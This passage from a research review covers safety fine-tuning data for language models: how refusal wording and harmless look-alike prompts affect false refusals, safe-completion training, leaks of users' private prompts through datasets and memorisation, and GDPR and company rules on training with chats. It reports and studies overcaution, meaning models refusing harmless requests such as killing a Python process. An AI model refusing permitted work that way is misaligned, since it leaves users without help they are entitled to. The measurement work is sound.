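The paper's abstract describes this term as a penalty on excessive concentration, but the formula rewards concentration. Suppose *k* is 1. The term is −0.6 if 60% of the variance lies in the top direction, and −0.25 if the variance is spread evenly over four directions. Training lowers the loss, so it moves the model towards −0.6. The paper's description next to the formula matches this, as it describes the term as encouraging variance to concentrate.

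With the new loss, the XSTest score of the model trained on the full mixture rose from 51% to 86%, and its scores on tests with harmful prompts improved too. The method may well work, but its explanation of false refusals can't be right as stated if concentration both causes them and fixes them. The sign in the code is worth checking before anyone uses the method.

### Can refusals vary?

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues defend their decision not to change the data. They argue that refusals have to be direct, unambiguous and legally defensible, which leaves few ways to word them, however varied the prompts are. Collecting more diverse data therefore "may have limited impact", they say.

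*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) directly tests the first half of this argument. Kim and Kim took 256 harmful prompts from a dataset by Bianchi and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that safety-tuned models may reject harmless requests, often in generic words. A language model rewrote the answers in several forms while keeping the content as constant as possible. Kim and Kim then trained Llama-3.1-8B on each version together with 1,024 general instructions. The table counts partial refusals of harmless prompts as refusals.

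| Answers to the harmful training prompts | AdvBench, harmful answered | MaliciousInstruct, harmful answered | XSTest, harmless refused | OKTest, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence only | 3% | 2% | 52% | 56% |
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 61% | 59% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 2% | 4% | 56% | 54% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then reasons | 2% | 2% | 45% | 45% |
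| Reasons, then refusal sentence | 2% | 4% | 40% | 46% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 6% | 29% | 40% |
| Reasons that name the request | 4% | 5% | 20% | 28% |

Training on fifteen refusal phrasings instead of one stock phrase lowered false refusals on XSTest by 16 points, with no measured loss of safety. Moving the refusal sentence to the end lowered them slightly more, and removing it lowered them twice as much. The most revealing result came from the polite opening "Thank you for asking!" It isn't a refusal, but it appeared only in answers to harmful prompts, and the model trained on it refused nearly as many harmless prompts as the model trained to apologise. A set phrase at the start of an answer seems to cause false refusals by committing the model to a warning before it has dealt with the request.

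Kim and Kim also attached the refusal sentence only to prompts containing a particular word. When the sentence was attached to "shoot" prompts, the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", compared with 88% when no training answer had the sentence. The effect was not always specific to the chosen word. The share of harmless questions about money that the model answered fell from 60% to 36% when the sentence was attached to "money", but it also fell to 42% when the sentence was attached to any of the other four words. With 50 questions per word, the six-point difference between 36% and 42% is three questions.

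Reasons without a refusal can be unclear, a drawback that these tests don't measure. An answer such as "Reading someone's messages in secret can be illegal and harms trust" doesn't state that the model won't help, and Liu and colleagues reasonably argue that refusals should be unambiguous. Putting the refusal at the end makes the answer clear and keeps most of the benefit of varied wording. The models trained on reasons also answered a few more of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct. For Mistral-7B, the rate rose from 0% with the usual refusal to 8% with reasons that named the request.

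Zhang and colleagues found a different benefit when they used an instruction-tuned model's analyses of why requests were harmful as the training answers. After training on 1,000 such answers and 9,000 ordinary ones, Llama-3-8B responded harmfully to 35.1% of AdvBench, compared with 41.9% after training on stock refusals. A further round of training on 10,000 harmless instructions raised the rates to 60.6% and 79.8%. The Qwen2.5-7B model trained on the analyses also stayed safer, at 58.7% against 74.8%, but it had started much safer and its rate rose slightly more. All of these models ended up unsafe, so better wording slows the damage from later training but does not prevent it.

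On false refusals, however, Zhang and colleagues report that their answers did about as well as stock refusals. This need not contradict Kim and Kim, because Zhang and colleagues allowed an answer to contain a refusal as long as it dealt with the particular request. Explaining a refusal is evidently not enough to prevent false refusals, and in Kim and Kim's experiment, adding reasons after the refusal sentence made false refusals slightly more common.

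### Teaching the difference with harmless prompts

Even if every refusal had to be worded the same way, developers could still change the examples of requests the model should answer. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) studied a model that should refuse to write political propaganda but answer factual questions about politics. They first trained Qwen3-8B on refusals alone. Its refusal rate on harmful political requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and harmful answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. However, it also refused 74% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2%.

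To correct this, the researchers wrote boundary pairs, which are two prompts on the same narrow subject with different aims. One pair concerns the Australian Border Force and the refugee policy of 2020. The harmless prompt asks what role the force played, and the harmful one asks for a text condemning its enforcement of the policy as malicious. (Plenty of people would call the second request ordinary political opinion. The boundary here is one developer's choice, as the researchers acknowledge.)

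They added the harmless half of about 5,000 such pairs to the training data, left the refusals unchanged, and tested the model on 1,539 new pairs.

| Training data | Harmless halves refused | Harmful halves refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without the harmless halves | 32.94% | 91.88% |
| With the harmless halves | 4.16% | 87.72% |

The model refused 443 fewer harmless requests and answered 64 more harmful ones. That trade-off looks attractive if the harmful requests are for political slogans, but few developers would accept it for requests about biological weapons.

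The benefit was also limited to the topic of the pairs. In a later comparison, adding the harmless halves cut false refusals on the political pairs from 53.0% to 4.6%, but the false refusal rate on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. A second model, a Qwen version of DeepSeek-R1, showed the same pattern. Learning to tell political facts from propaganda apparently doesn't teach a model that "kill a python process" is harmless. A developer would need pairs for every category of harm, so the work of covering harms described earlier has to be done twice, once with harmful prompts and once with similar harmless ones.

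For the broader problem, the source of the helpful answers mattered more. The researchers first mixed in 5,000 general prompts with answers from an existing dataset, SafeChain. They then kept almost the same prompts but replaced the answers with Qwen3-8B's own, after checking that these didn't refuse. False refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. This is probably because training on a model's own answers changes its behaviour less, but the researchers changed the source and added the check at the same time, so either could be responsible. Harmful responses also rose modestly. In other matched runs, changing only the random seed moved the XSTest rate by up to eight points, so chance could account for much of the ten-point fall.

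A second version of that experiment tests repetition more directly. Qwen3-8B had failed to produce a usable refusal for 8,009 harmful prompts, about a fifth of the total, so the researchers filled the gaps with neutral refusals borrowed from other prompts. When the training mixture included SafeChain's helpful answers, the model trained on borrowed refusals refused 25.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, ten points more than the model trained without those 8,009 prompts. This is consistent with generic refusals doing harm, although the added prompts were also the difficult ones. When the model wrote the helpful answers itself, the rate was 4.4% with borrowed refusals and 5.2% without them. Good helpful answers seem to have cancelled the effect of repetitive refusals.

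Liu and colleagues are too pessimistic about data. There may be only so many ways to word a refusal, as they argue, but false refusals also depend on where the refusal sentence appears, whether the training set contains harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, and who wrote the helpful answers. In the Less Is Safer experiments, making half of the examples harmless cut false refusals by about half. The share of safety data is a poor guide by itself, because "40% safety data" could mean 40% refusals, or 20% refusals and 20% harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

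### Partial answers in place of refusals

Some developers have moved away from treating refusal as the only safe answer. OpenAI's safe-completion method, which rewards an answer for being both safe and helpful, begins with supervised fine-tuning on three kinds of response. Yuan and colleagues describe them as follows:

| Request | Response in the training data |
|---|---|
| Harmless | A full answer |
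| Restricted but not forbidden | General guidance without operational detail |
| Impossible to answer safely, even in part | A polite refusal with a short reason and an alternative |

To produce the examples, OpenAI gives a reasoning model the prompt together with the policy for its category and has it choose one of the three. A judge model removes unsafe answers. OpenAI then takes the policy text out of the prompt, so the trained model has to apply the rules without seeing them.

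OpenAI also had to change its policy. Under its earlier rules on illegal acts, the model was supposed to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. Under the newer rules, the decision depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can answer a question about car thieves' methods with a broad overview of well-known techniques, but not with instructions. By the same logic, it could tell someone who asks how people spy on phones what kinds of spyware exist and how to check for them, but it would still refuse the flatmate question.

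These answers depend on the request, so they are less likely than apologies to become a single template. In OpenAI's controlled comparison, the helpfulness of safe answers to openly malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that increase comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a concrete alternative the second highest. The gains on harmless prompts were small, and the evaluation has no direct equivalent of the XSTest comparisons, so it provides less evidence about false refusals than about the quality of refusals.

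The remaining mistakes became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, GPT-5 was safer than the refusal-trained o3. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 is newer and differs in many other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to the training method alone, but the controlled pair of models showed a shift in the same direction on general prompts.

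Yuan and colleagues point out that Anthropic, like OpenAI, reports a preference for responses that both follow the policy and are more helpful, citing its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to replace bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own approach is more cautious, leaving the decision to refuse unchanged and altering only what follows.

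That caution is somewhat justified, since Uppaal and colleagues often found general answers to dual-use requests unsafe. Partial answers are also harder to annotate. An annotator can check a stock refusal at a glance, but needs subject knowledge to tell which details matter in a partial answer about pathogens or malware.

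## What users' prompts reveal and how it can leak

Language models and hired annotators wrote most of the training prompts described so far. Prompts from real conversations pose a greater privacy risk, because users often wrote about their own health, families or mistakes.

### What real prompts add

A red-teamer who invents a question about looking through a flatmate's phone usually makes its purpose clear. A real user might type "she left her phone unlocked again, is it illegal if i just look". That could be a question about the law or a first step towards spying, and a red-teamer is unlikely to write something so ambiguous. Real prompts also contain attack tactics that developers haven't thought of, which is why WildTeaming searched users' conversations for them.

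A classifier trained on one kind of text can do badly on another. Most earlier work on toxicity detection had used social media posts. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected real users' queries to an open-source chatbot and found that classifiers trained on existing toxicity datasets did poorly on them.

Wording alone may matter less. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) compares 184 harmful posts from the forum 4chan with rewrites by language models and reports no significant differences in its tests. But every rewrite started from a real post, so the comparison can't show whether a model would have produced the same ideas without one. The posts were also written for a forum rather than as requests to a chatbot.

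Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, trained a model on about 180,000 real instructions to write substitutes for them. They selected substitutes so that each topic was about as common as in the real data. A model trained on this selection had a win rate 8.6% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the unselected substitutes, so the mix of topics evidently matters. In a separate test with reinforcement learning, the substitutes did about as well as real instructions. However, these tests measured helpfulness, and the substitutes came from a model trained on real prompts.

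The case for using real prompts in safety training is plausible but indirect, because none of these experiments trains the same model on real and on invented harmful prompts and compares the results. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of each, labeled by the same annotators and answered by the same model, and then test both trained models on new prompts from users.

Real prompts also show how common each harm is, but only on the service they came from. WildChat, one of the largest public collections, came from a service that offered free, anonymous access to GPT models. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trust No Bot* that people may have used it for things that could get them banned elsewhere. A few heavy users also skew the frequencies. In a random sample of WildChat conversations, the most common task was writing stories, but when the sample included only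 one conversation per IP address, the most common task was asking for explanations. A developer who chose training examples in proportion to WildChat's frequencies could include far too much erotic fiction.

### Why safety data is more sensitive than ordinary chats

Most conversations with a chatbot are useless for safety training, so developers filter them. Suppose 2% of a service's conversations concern self-harm, and a filter selects 80% of these and 1% of the rest. About 62% of the selected conversations then concern self-harm. Filters for sex, abuse, illness and crime concentrate those topics in the same way. Filtering saves annotators a great deal of reading, but it also gathers the conversations that people would least want others to see.

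The label "self-harm" adds to the problem because it describes the person who typed the prompt, and it can be false. In this example, 38% of the selected conversations are about something else, and some may come from nurses or novelists. Annotators will correct many of these labels, but the AIMS results suggest that they also make mistakes with unclear prompts. If they label the flatmate question "stalking", the dataset will wrongly record a novelist as planning to spy on someone.

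Prompts can expose people who never used the chatbot. In WildChat, Mireshghallah and colleagues found a professor's request for a recommendation letter, which included a student's marks. The professor had agreed to share the conversation, but the student hadn't.

### How much people disclose

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected WildChat through two free chatbots, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree to the collection, use and sharing of their conversations. The published data includes each user's country and, according to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), their state. The researchers replaced each internet address with a hash, which is a code computed from the address.

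Before release, the WildChat team used Microsoft Presidio, a rule-based tool, to remove personally identifiable information (PII), such as names and email addresses. Mireshghallah and colleagues then ran a commercial PII detector from Microsoft on 5,000 of the released English conversations, with no more than one per hashed IP address. It found PII in over 70% of them.

That figure overstates the problem in some ways, because many of the names belong to characters in stories and the detector mistook pieces of code for web addresses. But nearly all the rarer detections that the researchers inspected, such as email and street addresses, were correct, and many belonged to real people. The supposed bank account numbers were all misidentified, but most were access keys for online services, which are also valuable to thieves.

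The researchers also had GPT-4 look for sensitive topics that a PII detector doesn't cover, such as sexual preferences and drug use. GPT-4 found one in almost 15% of the conversations. When the researchers checked 20 examples per topic by hand, about 87% of the labels were right, but that check doesn't measure how many conversations GPT-4 missed. They reported their findings to the WildChat team, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) says the team took steps to remove the additional information.

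LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from April to August 2023. Yu and colleagues examined a related dataset, Chatbot Arena Conversations, whose publishers had tried to remove every conversation containing personally identifiable information. They searched about 12,000 of its instructions with a language model, had people check the results, and found at least a thousand pieces of sensitive text, including details of people's jobs and studies.

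A newer and larger count, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), used complete ChatGPT histories that people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan were paid to donate. A language model found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. About a quarter of these disclosures concerned work or education. Physical illness, mental health, sex and dating, and criminal records together made up only 7.4%, but that is still about 32,000 messages of the kind safety filters are built to detect. People with more to hide may have declined to donate.

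*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports personal health information in 21.3% of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations, while physical and mental health together account for under 2% of messages in Zaman and Garimella's data. The first figure counts whole conversations, and its most common category is age, gender or occupation given as background to a question about health or fitness. The definitions differ too much for either number to be treated as the general rate of health disclosure.

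### Identifying someone without a name

Suppose a user writes the following (invented) prompt, and a filter has already removed the name:

> I'm [name removed] and I teach chemistry in Eastmere. I was on the minibus that went off the bridge in March, and since then I keep thinking about ending my life.

Many people share each detail, but very few share them all.

| What a reader knows | People who fit |
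|---|---|
| Lives in Eastmere | 9,000 adults |
| Lives in Eastmere and teaches chemistry | 5 |
| Lives in Eastmere and was on the minibus | 14 |
| Lives in Eastmere, teaches chemistry and was on the minibus | 1 |

Privacy researchers call a record *k*-anonymous if at least *k* people fit it equally well. For this prompt, *k* is 1. Anyone who followed the local news could work out which teacher wrote it, and would learn that the teacher is thinking about suicide. Removing the town as well would hardly help, since readers could find it in reports of the accident.

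*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) used a *k*-anonymity approach to study real prompts. From 40,000 messages in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the researchers selected 166 in which users disclosed facts about themselves. In some of these, NVIDIA's PII detector found no name, email address, company or location. Because the selection was strict, the 166 messages don't show how common such messages are.

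Details can also come from separate conversations. The same internet address always gives the same hash, so a reader of WildChat can combine messages sent from one address on different days. One message might mention Eastmere and another the chemistry lessons. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how users write stories with chatbots, also linked conversations from different addresses when the researchers suspected that one person had written them. They didn't try to identify the users, but someone else could.

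A long message history reveals a good deal about a user, even without rare details. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked a language model to infer facts about 1,057 users from the remaining messages. The model scored an F1 of 0.86 for country, compared with 0.26 for always guessing the most common one. For gender, it scored 0.76, compared with 0.52.

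The country result may be less impressive than it looks. The paper's discussion cites a second filter, for names and places, but the methods section describes using it only to count disclosures, so messages that name a place such as Lagos may have stayed in the data. The model also mistook half of the women for men, often because they asked about technical subjects. Inferring a country or gender reduces the number of people who could have written a prompt, but it doesn't identify anyone by itself, and a safety dataset often has one prompt per person, not a whole history.

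### Annotators, stored copies and published datasets

A prompt can leak long before anyone trains a model on it. Annotators are usually the first outsiders to read it. Each item usually gets three labels, and some also go to a reviewer, so three or four strangers may read the teacher's message. They may work for a contractor in another country. Yu and colleagues stress that protecting the trained model does not prevent this exposure. Annotators who are asked to delete names, as OpenAI's were for an early instruction-following model, still see the names first. Language models can replace some of these readers, but if another company runs the model, that company receives the prompt.

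The developer also has to store the prompts. Mireshghallah and colleagues list hacking, data breaches and ransomware among the risks to such collections, and a court can order a company to keep or hand over conversations. A training set holds another copy of the prompts, which may remain after the original chat is deleted. Safety data also includes harm labels, which make it easy for a thief to find the most damaging conversations.

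Leaks through published datasets are the hardest to undo. The WildChat team removes text when users ask, but it can't remove that text from copies people have already downloaded. Public datasets are also reused in other datasets, as when ToxicChat's real prompts went into K2's training mix. *Garden of Forking Prompts* reduces this problem by requiring people who use its data to fetch the conversations from the official WildChat dataset, so text that the WildChat team has removed shouldn't reappear.

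### What a fine-tuned model can repeat

The last way prompts can leak is through the model itself. A model can predict some training text, such as the grammar of an apology, from other examples, but it can't predict a phone number that way. If it has to produce a random four-digit number, its best guess gives each possibility a probability of 1 in 10,000, for a loss of 9.2. It can lower that loss only by memorising the number.

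Small datasets make this more likely in two ways. If a developer trains a model on 1,000 examples for five epochs (complete passes through the data), the model trains on each example five times, and each example accounts for a thousandth of the training, whereas a document in the original training data might appear once among billions.

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on student essays, medical cases and invented job applications. They split each dataset in half, trained a model on each half, and compared the probabilities the two models gave to a private detail that appeared in only one half. If the model trained on a phone number gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other gives it 1 in a million, the first has a log advantage of 6.9, which must come from training on that record.

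Models memorised more when they were trained on fewer examples or took larger training steps. Memorisation also kept rising after predictions on new text had stopped improving, up to about ten times as many epochs. Stopping training earlier prevented much of the memorisation, but not all of it.

The models memorised examples most when they were rare. When the researchers put 20 examples with unguessable answers into a set of 2,000, the models memorised them far more than when they trained on the same 20 alone. Training on the 20 alone stopped after one epoch because there was nothing general to learn. In the mixture, training on the other 1,980 examples kept improving the average score for several more epochs, and the models trained on the 20 again in each one. These were very small models, but the mechanism is a concern for safety data, where a few real prompts about a rare harm may be mixed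 with thousands of routine ones. Stopping training when the average score is best doesn't protect those few prompts from being memorised.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how many times a private detail must appear in fine-tuning data before someone can recover it from the model. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the data, between 1 and 50 times each, and trained four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters for three epochs. With ten copies, the researchers recovered 88% of the details from Gemma-2-2B and 64% from Llama-3.2-1B, but almost none from Gemma-3-1B. With 50 copies, the rate for Gemma-3-1B was 62%. In a follow-up that used the same 50 details for every number of copies, the rate for Gemma-2-2B rose from zero with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten.

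Most private details in a safety dataset appear only once or twice, and attackers rarely recovered such details in the test. The published totals for Gemma-2-2B imply at least 28 successes in 1,050 attempts on details with one or two copies. The test was also severe, because the models were being trained to output private details as their task and the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew the text just before the missing detail.

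In safety fine-tuning, personal details are usually in the prompt, and the loss usually covers only the answer. This should make the model less likely to memorise those details, but it may not be enough to protect them. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from German hospital records, with patients' names in the prompts but not in the plans. Fine-tuning made Llama-3.2-1B more confident about these names. In the stronger of two recovery tests, the number of correct names it produced, including repeats, rose from 25 to 91, but there were only 15 different names both before and after fine-tuning. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the count fell from 83 to 48. So models can memorise details from prompts, but this experiment provides only weak evidence of a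 large increase in leaks.

How often a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often it leaked. This seems to contradict Noor and colleagues, but they repeated each detail in the same surrounding text, while names in hospital records appear in many contexts. Some of the most frequent names were in page headers that didn't matter for the task, and the model memorised those names only when the researchers used much larger training steps.

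Some safety answers repeat personal details from the prompt, which brings those details back into the loss. An answer to the Eastmere teacher that begins "I'm so sorry about the accident on the bridge" trains the model to produce part of her story. Kim and Kim found that answers that name the request cause fewer false refusals than stock apologies, so the answer that serves the user better may also put their privacy at greater risk. None of these studies measured that trade-off.

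Removing names before training doesn't stop a model from memorising other details. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, planted invented medicines in artificial patient records and removed names and addresses from one version. At high levels of repetition, the models memorised the medicines about as well in both versions. The minibus accident would be a similar detail, distinctive but not of a type that PII filters are designed to remove.

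A leak doesn't have to be word for word either. A paraphrase of the teacher's message would still identify her, although a phone number is useless if one digit changes. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, showed that open models can repeat material from their later training stages, including prompts. Comparing texts by meaning uncovered at least ten times as much of this material as comparing strings of characters. Some matches may just be common types of question, and the published examples concern mathematics. The finding doesn't apply directly to closed models, whose users have less control over the input.

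*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, are highly resistant to extraction. However, Noor and colleagues also used LoRA and recovered most of the details they had repeated often. LoRA probably reduces the risk for text that appears once, but it isn't a reason to ignore duplicates.

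An attacker who can't recover a text may still be able to tell that it was in the training data. Noor and colleagues' test compared one planted detail from the training data with one from outside it, and picked the right one 74% of the time for Gemma-2-2B and 51% for Gemma-3-1B, where guessing gives 50%. The attacker must already have the text, so this is a narrower threat than extraction. But if a developer has said that a model was trained on conversations about self-harm, an attacker who knows that someone's message was among them also learns how the developer classified that person.

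## Legal and company rules on training with users' conversations

The teacher in the earlier example wrote that she had survived a minibus accident in Eastmere and kept thinking about ending her life. Suppose a chatbot's filter flags her message, and the developer wants to add it to a safety fine-tuning dataset after annotators label it "self-harm". Whether the developer may do so depends on the law where she lives and on what it disclosed to her in its privacy policy.

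### Reusing a flagged message in the EU

If the teacher lives in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to her message even after a filter has removed her name, because readers could still work out who she is. Article 6 lists six legal bases for using personal data, and a company needs one for each purpose. Her contract with the company can be the basis for answering her, since that is part of the service she signed up for. Training a model on the message is a separate purpose, and the company would have to rely on her consent or on its own "legitimate interests".

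A company that relies on legitimate interests doesn't have to ask the user first. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national regulators, considered this basis in its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the EDPB accepts it if the company passes the usual three-step test. The interest must be lawful, the company must need the data to pursue it, and the user's interests and rights must not outweigh it.

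Teaching a model to respond well to suicidal users is clearly a lawful interest. It is harder to show that using real conversations is necessary, because a regulator could ask why invented messages wouldn't do, and the studies of real prompts described earlier don't compare the two directly. The last step depends partly on what users could reasonably expect and on how the company limits the impact on them. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* lists two of the EDPB's examples of ways to limit that impact: pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with codes, and letting users opt out unconditionally from the outset.

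Two principles in Article 5 add further limits. Purpose limitation allows a company to reuse data only in ways compatible with the reason it collected them, and compatibility is harder to argue for more sensitive data. Data minimisation allows the company to use only the data its purpose requires. For example, training a model to answer a suicidal message doesn't require the details about Eastmere or the bridge.

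Article 9 is the biggest obstacle. It prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, including data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions, unless one of its exceptions applies, and legitimate interest isn't one of them. The teacher's message reveals something about her health, so the developer would need an exception as well as a legal basis. The obvious exception is explicit consent, but a setting that was on by default doesn't provide it. Another exception covers uses of data that are necessary to protect the vital interests of a person who is incapable of consenting. That might justify sharing her message with an ambulance service, but not training on it months later. There is also an exception for research, but it depends on a specific EU or national law.

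The ban can affect more than the flagged messages. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the ban covers the whole set unless an exception applies. Chatbot conversations often mix the two in this way.

The safest way to use the message as she wrote it is therefore with her explicit consent. Asking for consent while she is describing suicidal thoughts would be a terrible idea, so the developer would have to ask later or anonymize the text before using it.

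### Labelling, training and deletion

Labelling creates new personal data. If the developer can still link the label "self-harm" to the teacher, the label is information about her health, so Article 9 applies to it too. If the label is wrong, the GDPR gives her the right to have it corrected. External annotators need a contract that limits what they may do with the messages, and sending messages to annotators outside the EU requires additional safeguards.

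Article 10 raises a similar problem for prompts about crime. Companies may process data relating to criminal convictions and offences only under official control or where a law authorises it. The question about reading a flatmate's messages may or may not relate to an offence, since the user may never act on it. The case is clearer if he writes that he has been reading them for weeks. A collection of real harmful prompts is likely to include some confessions.

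A model trained on personal data may itself contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board leaves regulators to decide case by case whether such a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. Tests of how often a model repeats its training text are therefore legal as well as technical evidence.

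Article 17 gives the teacher a right to have her message deleted in several situations, such as when she withdraws her consent or the company used the message unlawfully. The company can delete the stored chat and the copy in the dataset fairly easily. Removing the message's influence from a trained model is much harder and may require retraining the model.

The EDPB's opinion also covers models trained on unlawfully processed data. If the same company keeps using such a model, or another company deploys it, regulators have to judge whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If the company properly anonymises the model before deployment, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation, so the earlier breach shouldn't affect whether that operation is lawful. The company may still be liable for the breach itself.

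### A proposed EU rule for AI training

These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included a new GDPR article, 88c, on AI and legitimate interest. Agence Europe (2026) reported that member states opposed the article in a draft dated April 15, 2026, although the EDPB and the data protection authority for EU institutions had supported it if it included safeguards. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that member states had agreed on a position that restores the article as 88 bis.

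According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the new article would let companies develop and operate AI with personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Many companies already do this, so the article would confirm a practice whose legality is disputed. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), which draws on the privacy group noyb, describes a stronger rule, under which the law would presume that a company's interest outweighs the user's. Under the milder reading, the developer would still have to weigh its interest against the teacher's, while a presumption would largely decide the question in the developer's favor before anyone looked at her message.

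Accounts also differ on the definition of personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation. The Paypers reports a narrower definition that would often exclude user IDs and IP addresses. They may be describing the same amendment, with White reporting its wording and The Paypers its expected effect. The teacher's message identifies her through its content, so it might still count as personal data even if her user ID did not.

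Aholainen (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes another proposed change, an exception for special-category data that a developer incidentally finds in a training set. The exception would suit someone who collects millions of ordinary chats and finds a few about depression, but it would suit a safety dataset poorly, because the developer chose the teacher's message for what it reveals about her.

None of these GDPR changes was law in late October 2026, so Articles 6 and 9 still applied unchanged. The Council still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose position Cornelißen expected in February 2027.

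### The same message in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy, covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it does not cover most conversations with a general chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their users, for example by breaking a promise in a privacy policy. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FTC ordered three companies to delete personal information they had used to train AI systems, along with the algorithms. When the paper was written, the FTC had taken no such action against a large developer of language models.

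Unlike the GDPR, California's Consumer Privacy Act lets a company collect and use the teacher's message without first establishing a legal basis, but it gives her rights over the message afterwards, including rights to see it, correct it and have it deleted. She can also limit how the company uses her health information, which the law treats as sensitive, but only if the company is using it to infer characteristics about a person. A developer could argue that it only wants an example of a certain kind of message, but attaching the label "self-harm" to her account would undermine that argument.

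King and colleagues count 19 other states that have passed consumer privacy laws since California's took effect in 2020. A Washington law on health data, including mental health data, is closer to the GDPR. It requires consent for uses beyond the service the person requested. Federal law also requires parental consent before an online service for children collects personal information from a child under 13. A developer with users across the country may find it easier to apply the strictest of these rules to everyone than to work out where each message came from.

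### What company policies allow

King and colleagues examined 28 policies and help pages from six US developers as they stood in May 2025, and added a change Anthropic announced that August. They concluded that all six train on consumers' chats by default but usually exclude business customers' chats. They based the conclusion about Amazon on a notice in the chat window, because the company's privacy policy didn't mention AI training.

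The table compares four of the companies. The Anthropic column is based on Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy and help pages, and the other columns are based on King and colleagues' analysis.

| | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, May 2025 | Google, May 2025 | Meta, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on consumer chats by default | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opt-out | Account setting | Available | Reported inconsistently | No clear route |
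| Retention | Up to 5 years if used for training; within 30 days of deletion otherwise | Some or all chats kept indefinitely | 18 months by default; 3 years if a person reviewed the chat | No fixed limit |
| Flagged chats may be used despite an opt-out | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

"Not reported" doesn't mean that a company has no such exception. King and colleagues write that they found no clear way for Google's users to opt out, but their table lists one. The table is probably right, since Gemini has had a setting that keeps future chats out of training.

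Anthropic has changed its rules the most. Until 2025 it trained on consumer chats only if the user had agreed or had reported the chat, or if its safety systems had flagged it. It then switched to using chats unless the user objects (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to choose a setting, and after that they had to choose before they could continue (Anthropic, 2025, *Updates to our consumer terms*). A forced choice gives people more notice than a setting in a menu, but people in a hurry to get back to work may click through it without reading.

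That policy was still in place a year later. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists the changes that took effect in July 2026, such as new terms on identity checks and connected apps, and states that users can still control whether their conversations improve its models. This control has an exception, which is the part of the policy that matters most for safety data.

### How the safety exception widened

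An earlier Anthropic *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to train models for its Trust and Safety team on flagged conversations. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) likewise reported that Anthropic could use flagged prompts to improve its abuse detection, but not its language models. Under that arrangement, the teacher's message might be used to train a guard model that nobody outside the company can examine.

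Anthropic's newer wording goes further. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared the company's January and July 2026 policies. Under both, Anthropic will use flagged conversations for "model improvement", even after an opt-out, to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance AI safety research". This wording is broad enough to cover safety fine-tuning of Claude itself. Anthropic's help page, *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, is narrower and mentions detecting violations and training models for the Safeguards team. Someone who read only the help page could reasonably expect that her flagged chats would not be used to train Claude.

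According to the same help page, Anthropic separates the chats users have allowed it to train on from their account details, such as email addresses, and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Even after both steps, the chat may still mention the accident that identifies the teacher.

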